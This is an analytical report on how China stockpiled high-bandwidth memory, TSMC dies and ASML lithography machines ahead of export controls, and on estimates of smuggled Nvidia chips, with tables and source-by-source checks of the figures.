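Stockpiled high-bandwidth memory turns into accelerators slowly because it is added last. JP Morgan estimates that going from a blank wafer at SMIC to a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A company with stockpiled memory can keep finishing chips as long as dies arrive, so memory bought in 2024 could first appear in a data centre in 2026.

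### Buying before the rule of December 2024

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*). Three unnamed sources said the companies had bought more since early that year because they expected American restrictions. One of them said China had supplied about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Other buyers included Tencent, satellite manufacturers and Haawking, a chip design start-up.

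The 30% figure comes from one person, and it is a better measure of Samsung's dependence on China than of China's stockpile. Samsung had failed to get its memory into the main Western accelerators, so it had memory to spare and few other large customers. China's share of its sales would have been high even without a rush to stockpile.

Buyers had months of warning. Reuters had reported the week before that a new export package would cover HBM, and the Taipei Times carried a report that Washington was considering curbs on all three suppliers. The rule came out four months later.

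Most of the Chinese demand was for HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best memory on sale. Huawei had designed its Ascend chips to use it, and newer memory was hard to get. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold out its 2024 production and nearly all of 2025's, much of it to suppliers of American AI companies.

The US licence requirement of December 2024 also covered HBM stacks made in South Korea, including Samsung's. The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed count of the stacks that reached China before the rule took effect. Its report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the four weeks between announcement and enforcement. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung must have had most of those 7 million finished or in production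 before the rule was announced. The report estimates a total of 13 million stacks from all suppliers and routes.

The bureau's rule covered memory with more than two gigabytes a second of bandwidth for each square millimetre of the stack. HBM2E exceeds that threshold, although the same analysis describes the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The December rush is consistent with HBM2E being covered, since buyers had no reason to hurry for memory that would stay legal.

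### Dies from TSMC

American rules had barred Huawei from ordering Ascend dies from TSMC since 2020, so it got them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that placed the orders. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth about $500 million.

Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained from TSMC have risen. In October 2024, SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described the supply as "relatively low volume" compared with SMIC's output. By 2025 SemiAnalysis had raised its estimate to more than 2.9 million dies. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, which says that many dies would be enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs.

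The higher figure is consistent with a total cost of $500 million. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer, and 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers. That works out to at most $14,000 a wafer. Analysts usually put TSMC's price for a 7-nanometre wafer at around $10,000. Defective dies would raise the number of wafers needed, which would bring the implied price closer to that estimate.

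TechInsights took apart Huawei 910C chips and found TSMC dies and HBM2E memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say other Chinese customers bought the Samsung memory and passed it on.

### From stacks to accelerators

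Each 910C uses eight stacks, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, so 13 million stacks would make about 1.6 million 910Cs, which is also SemiAnalysis's figure. This simple calculation assumes that Huawei received every stack, used them all in 910Cs and lost none in packaging.

Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, but assumes that 80% reached Huawei and that one package in five fails. It then subtracts the memory in chips Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

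| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Estimated Chinese stock | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, at four stacks each plus packaging losses | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs, at eight stacks each plus packaging losses | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work. Over the whole period, the stock would yield about 1.2 million accelerators of both kinds.

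The amount left over is much less certain than the total, because it is a small difference between two large estimates. The remainder would make 150,000 910Cs if Huawei received 70% of the stacks, and 410,000 if it received 90%. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's model has some left for 2026.

Huawei's past output is uncertain too. In *Huawei doubles AI chip output*, Gao (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, half the number in Epoch AI's calculation. Using 300,000 in the table leaves 5.9 million stacks, enough for 590,000 more 910Cs, which is almost exactly the reported plan for 2026. The match could be a coincidence, but if Huawei had that much memory left, it would have had good reason to plan that number.

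No second count has confirmed the figure of 13 million stacks or the smuggling estimates. SemiAnalysis's total includes "methods of shipment" other than direct sales, so some of those stacks may have arrived after the rule. Epoch AI treats all 13 million as bought before the rule and then adds memory smuggled in 2025, which raises its estimate for 2026 from 280,000 910Cs to 430,000. It may therefore count some stacks twice.

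### Memory as a limit on Huawei's output

SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that Huawei would finish 805,000 Ascends that year, and that it could have finished 1,175,000 with enough HBM. For 2026, it expected Huawei to finish about 300,000 910Cs with the memory available, compared with more than 5 million without that limit. It noted that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but had not asked for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools. SemiAnalysis was arguing for stricter enforcement, so its most dramatic numbers call for some caution, though the negotiators' request also suggests that HBM was the main constraint.

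Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice its 2025 total, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number. But half of them are a new model, the 950PR, which probably has no HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses memory closer to the kind found in phones and laptops, which CXMT can make in volume.

Huawei's 950PR chip reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C. This limits a 70-gigabyte model to about 23 words a second in a single stream of text, compared with about 46 on a 910C. Huawei therefore aims the chip at "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read, so slow memory matters less at this stage.

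Epoch AI estimates that the other half of the 2026 output consists of 430,000 910Cs with foreign memory, 240,000 of the faster 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Memory limited the types of chips Huawei could make more than the total number.

Prices in late 2026 also point to a shortage. Reuters reported in September that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than two months before, as the cost of HBM rose sharply. Even the older 910C rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, according to TrendForce. Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, so the export controls explain only part of these increases.

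In November, Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei's next flagship, the 960DT, is due in early 2027 and will reportedly still rely on Samsung and SK Hynix for a considerable part of its memory (unwire.hk, *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300*, 2026).

### Chinese-made HBM in 2026

By October 2025, CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, to Huawei and planned mass production for 2026, according to Digitimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. Mujtaba later reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that mass production had been delayed to the second half of that year.

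By late October 2026 CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E, one generation further on. Only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E it made was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of the report's two sources said the memory performed more like HBM3 in tests. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output.

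Earlier forecasts of Chinese HBM supply in 2026 now look optimistic, some very much so. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million Chinese stacks, enough for some 600,000 accelerators at a 70% yield. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 Chinese-supplied 950DTs, which use four stacks each, would require about a million working stacks. Yet in late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume. Unless Huawei has an undisclosed source, even a million stacks is probably too high.

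Such a source is possible. Huawei sells its 950 chips with memory under its own brand names and does not say who makes that memory. In February 2027 it is due to present a new HBM design at an engineering conference, with twice the data-pin density of anything Samsung or SK Hynix mass-produces, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Huawei has not disclosed the manufacturer, the yield, or whether the design can be made in volume.

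### Parts for products already planned

The stocks of memory and dies match closely. The 910B and the 910C both use four stacks of HBM per die, so 2.9 million TSMC dies need 11.6 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share at 10.4 million. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so Huawei had a use for every stack it could get. The purchases look like parts for chips Huawei was already selling.

Huawei's stockpiled HBM2E has little use outside the 910C. The 950DT needs faster memory, and even its smaller version needs 24 gigabytes in each of its four memory positions, while the stockpiled stacks mostly hold 16. Huawei therefore had to put the HBM2E into 910Cs within a few years or find another chip for it. This made the stockpile a poor preparation for a decade of AI competition, although Huawei might have bought newer memory if any supplier had been free to sell it.

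A company that expected nothing more from AI than steady demand for accelerators would still have bought these parts. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, Huawei's 10.4 million stacks would have cost about $2.5 billion, and the TSMC wafers add $0.5 billion. Epoch AI's figures imply about 890,000 910Cs, which would sell for about $12 billion at early-2026 prices. That leaves about $9 billion to cover packaging, boards, SMIC's dies and profit.

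Huawei also had more reason than anyone to expect a cutoff. It had already lost TSMC as a supplier, and by 2024 it was buying through intermediaries, so its purchases are weak evidence of how highly it valued AI. The satellite manufacturers are the most informative of the other buyers, because they were stocking up on the same memory in the same months but had no large language models to train.

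## Lithography machines and other chipmaking tools

SMIC uses ASML lithography machines to print Huawei's Ascend dies, and CXMT uses them to make memory. Chinese customs records list the value and country of origin of each declared machine, so these purchases are better documented publicly than those of accelerators or HBM. Both the number of machines imported and their value more than doubled in 2023, the year Dutch licensing began.

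### Imports in 2023

In January 2023, ASML expected its sales in China to stay flat that year at about €2.2 billion ($2.36 billion). *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (Shen, 2023) reported that customs recorded $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines entering China from January to July alone, 64.8% more than in the same months of 2022, according to the consultancy JW Insights. Imports in July were $626 million, nearly eight times the July 2022 figure. The Dutch licence requirement was due to start on 1 September.

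Imports then grew even faster. *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* (Hsiao, 2024) reports that China imported $7.24 billion of Dutch chipmaking equipment in 2023, including 176 lithography machines, compared with $2.56 billion and 78 machines in 2022. The 2023 total also includes 68 Dutch tools of other kinds, which would have cost less than $0.2 billion at $2.7 million each, the average price of an imported machine for depositing thin films. Subtracting those tools and the lithography imports from the first seven months leaves about $4.5 billion of lithography machines for the last five.

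| Period in 2023 | Imports of Dutch lithography machines | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | $1.95 billion | $0.33 billion |
| July | $0.63 billion | $0.63 billion |
| August to December (estimate) | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion |

The machines were also getting more expensive. In November China imported 16 of them for $762.7 million, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. The average price was about $48 million, compared with roughly $40 million over the whole year and $30 million in 2022. Shipments evidently included a larger share of the best immersion models, which ASML could not send to China after 1 January 2024. Hsiao reports a steeper rise, from about $14 million to nearly $30 million, but that average covers all Dutch tools and rose partly because China bought fewer of the cheap ones.

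Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, called the imports a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" in South China Morning Post's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. The timing before the deadline fits his description. But ASML, like Nvidia that October, had its own reason to ship early, so the timing does not show whether ASML or its Chinese customers were in a hurry.

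### Two ways of counting China's share

ASML's total sales include new machines, which it calls system sales, and servicing and upgrades for machines it has already sold. News reports often describe China's share of system sales as its share of revenue, which makes China look more important to the company than it is. For example, press reports described the €2.2 billion that ASML forecast in sales to China for 2023 as 14% of annual revenue, but it is 14% of about €16 billion, and ASML's total sales that year were €27.6 billion.

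| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | |
| 2023 | 29% (46% in the third quarter, 39% in the fourth) | |
| 2024 | 41% (49% in the first quarter) | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% |
| 2026 | 19% in the first quarter, 14% in the second | 19% in the first nine months |

China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, and 29.1% of its total sales, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) applies the 33% to ASML's total revenue of €32.7 billion, which would give €10.8 billion in sales to China. Using the 29.1% share gives €9.5 billion.

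Neither share is a good guide to the number of machines China buys. An EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million and none go to China, so strong EUV sales elsewhere push down China's share of sales revenue even if it buys as many immersion machines as before. Of the lithography machines ASML sold, 29% went to China in 2022, 44% in 2023 and 59% in 2024. These figures come from the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It collected sales data from ASML and four other large toolmakers, the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

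### How much the backlog explains

ASML's executives have consistently attributed the surge in sales to China to old orders. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in January 2025 that the company was still working through a backlog from 2022, when its capacity "was not big enough to fulfil the whole market" (Bermingham 2025, *Dutch exports to China tumble*).

China imported 93 Dutch lithography machines in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023, according to customs data. ASML has said it was filling less than half of its orders in those years. If it filled exactly half of its Chinese orders in 2022, Chinese customers had ordered 156 machines and were still waiting for 78 at the end of the year. Delivering those 78 in 2023 would leave 98 machines, about the same as in 2021. By this rough estimate, a backlog of the size ASML describes could account for the whole increase in 2023, and it would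 also fit the dip in 2022.

When ASML predicted flat sales to China in January 2023, it already had the orders from late 2022, so it did not then plan to fill them that year. Production slots must have opened up later, probably because customers elsewhere postponed deliveries during the 2023 slump in the chip industry. Chinese buyers took everything ASML offered them early. A company afraid of losing access would do that, but so would one that had simply been waiting too long.

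The backlog of orders from 2022 is a weaker explanation for 2024. Evertiq gives ASML's lead time as about 18 months, so machines ordered in late 2022 should have arrived by the middle of 2024. The House Select Committee found that Chinese manufacturers nearly tripled their orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024, while their orders for the newly banned NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The committee may be using "orders" to mean deliveries. Even so, the buyers switched to the best model they could legally get and bought far more of it, which the 2022 backlog does not explain.

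The committee also separates immersion machines from dry ones, which print without the layer of water and handle the coarser layers of a chip. China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of dry machines also rose, from 36% to 52% and then 64%, although the Dutch licensing rules for DUV machines concerned immersion models. A chip factory needs both kinds, so new Chinese factories would raise both shares, as would weak demand elsewhere. At best, fear of the Dutch rules explains only why the immersion share rose faster.

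### Lithography machines without etchers

Chinese imports of machines that deposit thin films and machines that etch patterns into them did not grow at a similar pace to imports of lithography machines, according to Hsiao's customs figures. A new chip factory needs all three, so the difference suggests that Chinese companies did not buy lithography machines only to fill new factories.

| Imports from all countries | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
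|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (main customs category) | $2.55 billion | $7.10 billion | +179% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | $3.72 billion | $4.88 billion | +31% |
| Dry plasma etching | $3.75 billion | $4.40 billion | +17% |

This pattern would appear if companies were storing lithography machines for later, but also if they already had their etchers and were waiting for ASML to work through its backlog. Local toolmakers' share of the Chinese market, mostly outside lithography, rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% by 2023, which explains a little of the gap. American rules also held back some purchases of other tools. China's direct equipment imports from the United States fell by 4% in 2023, while those from Japan rose by 28%.

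China's imports of Japanese chipmaking equipment also show a deadline effect. They grew fastest in July and December, and Japan's export controls took effect on 23 July 2023.

### The fall in 2025 and 2026

China's share of ASML's system sales peaked at 49% in the first quarter of 2024. If Chinese companies had only moved purchases of ASML's best models forward to beat the January 2024 deadline, deliveries should have dropped after it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* (2024) notes that virtually all the machines shipped that quarter were for older kinds of chip and fell under no restriction.

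The first clear fall came a year later. Dutch exports of all goods to China were 10.4% lower in March 2025 than a year before, after growing 11% over 2024. In October 2025 Fouquet said business in China had been "very high" for two or three years and would return to a "more reasonable" level, according to Caixin's *ASML Warns Two-Year China Sales Surge Is Coming to an End* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026 China's share of ASML's system sales was back at its 2022 level.

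Sales to China have almost certainly fallen in euros too. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. For sales to China to match the €9.5 billion of 2025, total sales would have to reach about €48 billion, 45% more than in 2025. They grew by 18% over the two years to 2025. Most Chinese factories could still legally buy the NXT:1980i, so the fall could be a dip after stockpiling.

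The fall may also have other causes. ASML's Chinese sales include machines for foreign-owned factories in China. When the company warned of the fall, it cited the loss of fast-track US licence exemptions for Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Micron as well as weaker local demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. Supply was also tight by 2026. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *After stock market whiplash, Korea's chip industry now faces growing China risk*, Roh Geun-chang, head of research at Hyundai Motor Securities, said that ASML and other toolmakers had no spare capacity for China. In October 2026 Fouquet called Chinese demand strong and expected new factories to support it in 2027 and beyond, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. If he and Roh are right, some Chinese buyers would have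 bought more machines had ASML been able to supply them.

Output is better evidence of stockpiling than orders are. CXMT's share of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, rose from around 3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later, while deliveries of new machines to China were falling. CXMT was probably expanding production with equipment it already had. The chip analyst Lee Joo-wan told the Korean newspaper that Chinese memory makers had stockpiled a huge amount of equipment because of US sanctions and had been bringing it into use since 2025. Some delay between buying equipment and using it is normal. Even Samsung, which doesn't expect to be cut off, takes more than three and a half years to get from starting a factory to producing wafers, according to its memory chief.

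### The three-year stock

Reports of Chinese companies filling warehouses with chipmaking equipment go back to early 2023, when the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports but had not published the terms. Pan's *Tech war* described Chinese chip companies scrambling to buy equipment, spare parts and materials. Sources cited in TechSpot's *Chinese companies are filling warehouses with chipmaking equipment* said some had filled several warehouses.

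The most specific claim about a reserve came in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that CXMT and YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, had enough ASML machines to cover three years of expansion, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Clubic's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* attributes the estimate to a single source. How many machines that means depends on the companies' expansion plans, which are ambitious. YMTC is expected to go from 180,000 wafers a month to 400,000 in 2028, and CXMT to double its capacity by the same year.

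Some of these machines would be held for a future factory even without stockpiling. CXMT planned to start fitting out its Shanghai plant in the second half of 2026 and to produce in volume in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But a company with ordinary plans would not hold three years' worth of lithography machines when the supplier delivers in about a year and a half. If the Financial Times source is right, this is the clearest reported stockpile, in the strict sense, of any of the goods, because the machines are held for factories that do not exist yet.

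The three-year figure covers machines but not spare parts, which may matter more. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does the work on site. Without routine ASML maintenance, China's fleet would deteriorate sharply within a year, according to a report that TrendForce summarised in December 2025. IO+ estimates that yields would suffer after 12 to 18 months.

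Chinese factories have started to buy parts on secondary markets, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The parts include wafer stages, optical elements and sensors, some of them from dismantled machines outside China, and independent engineers install them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many parts the companies hold. A three-year supply of machines protects the companies well against a ban on sales but much less against a ban on servicing.

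### Counting the machines

ASML publishes its sales by region and by type of machine, but not by both together. When the Dutch government began requiring licences for the more advanced immersion machines in September 2023, it decided to leave them out of its public disclosures on sensitive exports because the figures would be easy to trace to one company. *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (Sterling, 2025) found that the official report for 2023 ranked China sixth among destinations for Dutch goods with military uses, at €253 million. China would have ranked first if ASML's machines had been included.

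Outside estimates therefore rest on a few numbers, and some of them share a source. Fedasiuk and Torres multiply the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide in 2024 by the 70% share to estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90, so their figure is not an independent check on the House Select Committee's.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new Washington think tank, published the largest estimate in October 2026. It found that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 ASML immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026, excluding those sent to foreign companies' factories in China. About 270 are NXT:1980i models, 28 are more advanced and some 45 are older, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. If so, more than half of the 343 machines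 arrived in those two years.

ASML's published figures are consistent with this but don't confirm it. ASML sold 131 immersion machines worldwide in 2025, so the CTS numbers would put China's share at 68% that year, after 70% in 2024. The 2024 figure is suspiciously close to the one implied by the committee's share. The committee measured all sales to China, presumably including those to foreign-owned factories, while CTS says it excluded them. Either foreign companies bought almost no immersion machines for their Chinese factories in 2024, or CTS counted some foreign companies' machines as Chinese.

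The cost estimate is also slightly off. CTS puts the two years' purchases at more than $13 billion, or about $73 million a machine, but Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik* gives €60 million, about $70 million, as the top price for a DUV machine. These discrepancies matter little, because even if the 2024 and 2025 purchases were a fifth smaller, Chinese chipmakers would still have bought more than 140 machines in two years. A bigger problem is that CTS counted imports rather than machines in use, and Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the more advanced machines are running.

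### What the machines make and who bought them

The NXT:1980i can make AI chips, as those who want tighter controls stress, but Huawei needs very few of these machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million dies. About 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer, and industry insiders put the yield from this method at about 40%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Huawei would therefore need about 50,000 wafers to meet its target.

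A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need two to four passes each. Assume, generously, that every step uses an immersion machine and that all twelve difficult layers take four passes. Then

*passes per wafer = 68 + (12 × 4) = 116*

and the whole target takes about 5.8 million passes. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one machine could do at most 2.4 million a year. Working at a third of that rate, seven or eight machines could print all of Huawei's dies. CTS arrives at much the same answer by its own route, since it estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 chips of the 910C class a year, given enough other equipment. Even with five times the target, Huawei would need fewer than 40 of the 343 machines.

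Most of the fleet must therefore be printing, or waiting to print, other chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in January 2024 that Chinese orders came mainly from makers of such older and mid-range chips. Making memory also takes many machines, and CXMT's newest DRAM needs four passes for its finest pattern. CXMT's finances suggest that current profits were not its reason for buying machines. It lost money in the first nine months of 2025, when its suppliers' Chinese sales were still high. It made ¥132 billion ($19.6 billion) in the same months of 2026 because memory was scarce worldwide.

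Chipmakers could still reassign machines from car chips to AI chips, which worries CTS and AEI, but this would take far more than lithography. Huawei's output in 2026 depends on memory, and at today's yields each extra wafer is expensive. SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which also relies on immersion machines, costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and yields as little as 20%. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

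State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. That revenue totalled $38 billion, 66% more than in 2022. The state's Made in China 2025 programme set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign equipment, including a Chinese immersion machine by 2025, and a series of state funds has since put an estimated $100 billion into the chip industry. No Chinese company met that deadline with a commercially viable machine, so state planners had to buy Dutch ones in the meantime. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to Huawei's network of suppliers, expects to build 12 DUV machines in 2026, and the bank UBS judges Chinese lithography to be about where ASML was in 2004.

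Some buyers had more specific reasons to hurry. Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, when many of them were still free to buy. Washington added several, including the Huawei-linked chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu, in December 2024. The committee sees them as stand-ins for companies that were already listed. They may also have expected to be listed, since two leading committee members had publicly named both firms to the Commerce Department in October.

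### The MATCH Act

Chinese chipmakers now have reason to expect a much broader cutoff. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking tools. The bill covers all immersion DUV machines. If talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment. It would also have to require licences for repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories, and normally refuse those licences.

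Zhang reports that three House committee chairmen called on 12 November for Congress to attach the bill to the annual defence act, and that the office of its lead sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, expects Congress to do so. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill. Dassen argues that it would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since he estimates that a full ban on servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%. In early December, Congress was due to decide within weeks whether to include the bill in the defence act, which nearly always passes.

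The bill gives allies 150 days to agree, and the government can extend that by up to 90 days. If ASML still takes about 18 months to deliver a machine, as it did in 2023, a Chinese company that waited for the vote before ordering one would probably not receive it before the restrictions began. To have machines by then, the company would have had to order them in 2025 or earlier.

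## Smuggled chips: how many, and how the estimates are made

Since late 2023, smugglers have brought banned Nvidia servers into China in large numbers, and customs statistics don't include them. A server is about the size of a large suitcase. A ban on selling lithography machines is harder to evade because each machine weighs many tonnes and needs regular visits from the maker's engineers.

Smugglers usually divert controlled chips from legitimate sales channels towards a forbidden destination, often through a company outside China that claims to want them for its own data centre. Brokers in China then resell the chips on a gray market, where they advertise openly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. Researchers can count chips either when they are diverted or when they are resold.

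### From thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands

In 2023, the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist forecast that large-scale smuggling, if it developed, would bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips into China a year. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report published that year by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found smuggling only "to a limited extent" but predicted more, because Chinese demand was rising while the US restricted the best chips.

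The forecast looked low within a year. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. That summer The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One broker sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, $100 million in deals by each of the eight networks would amount to 16,000 chips.

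Grunewald and Fist returned to the question in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They simulated two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries, and another in which real cloud companies buy large lots directly from server makers and pass some of the chips on.

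Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for single cards about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. Sellers would then have been holding more than two-thirds of the year's estimated inflow, which is hard to believe during a shortage. Several brokers were probably advertising the same chips, or exaggerating. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

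*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the count to 2025. It counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100 and added 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025, for a total of 452,000. This slightly overstates the 2024 total, because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s.

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026.

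| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2023 | Forecast, per year | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips | |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

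A 90% range means that the estimators think there is a one-in-ten chance that the true number is outside it. The last three estimates overlap substantially, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about how many gray-market sellers there are and how much each one sells. If those assumptions are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

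At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity and about 3% of the world's. At the top of its range, they would make up most of China's capacity at the end of 2025.

### The cases behind the count

Epoch AI's first method starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The second number is larger because many of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

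Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the total.

| Case | H100e in Epoch AI's list | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from Supermicro | 141,000 | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one is a fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | US criminal investigation and trade blacklist; no announced charges; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
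| Li Ming | 5,600 | Fraud charges in Singapore; he is on bail |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Other cases and brokers | About 11,000 | Mostly press reports |

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men associated with the American server maker Supermicro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang is still at large. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which says it knew nothing of the scheme.

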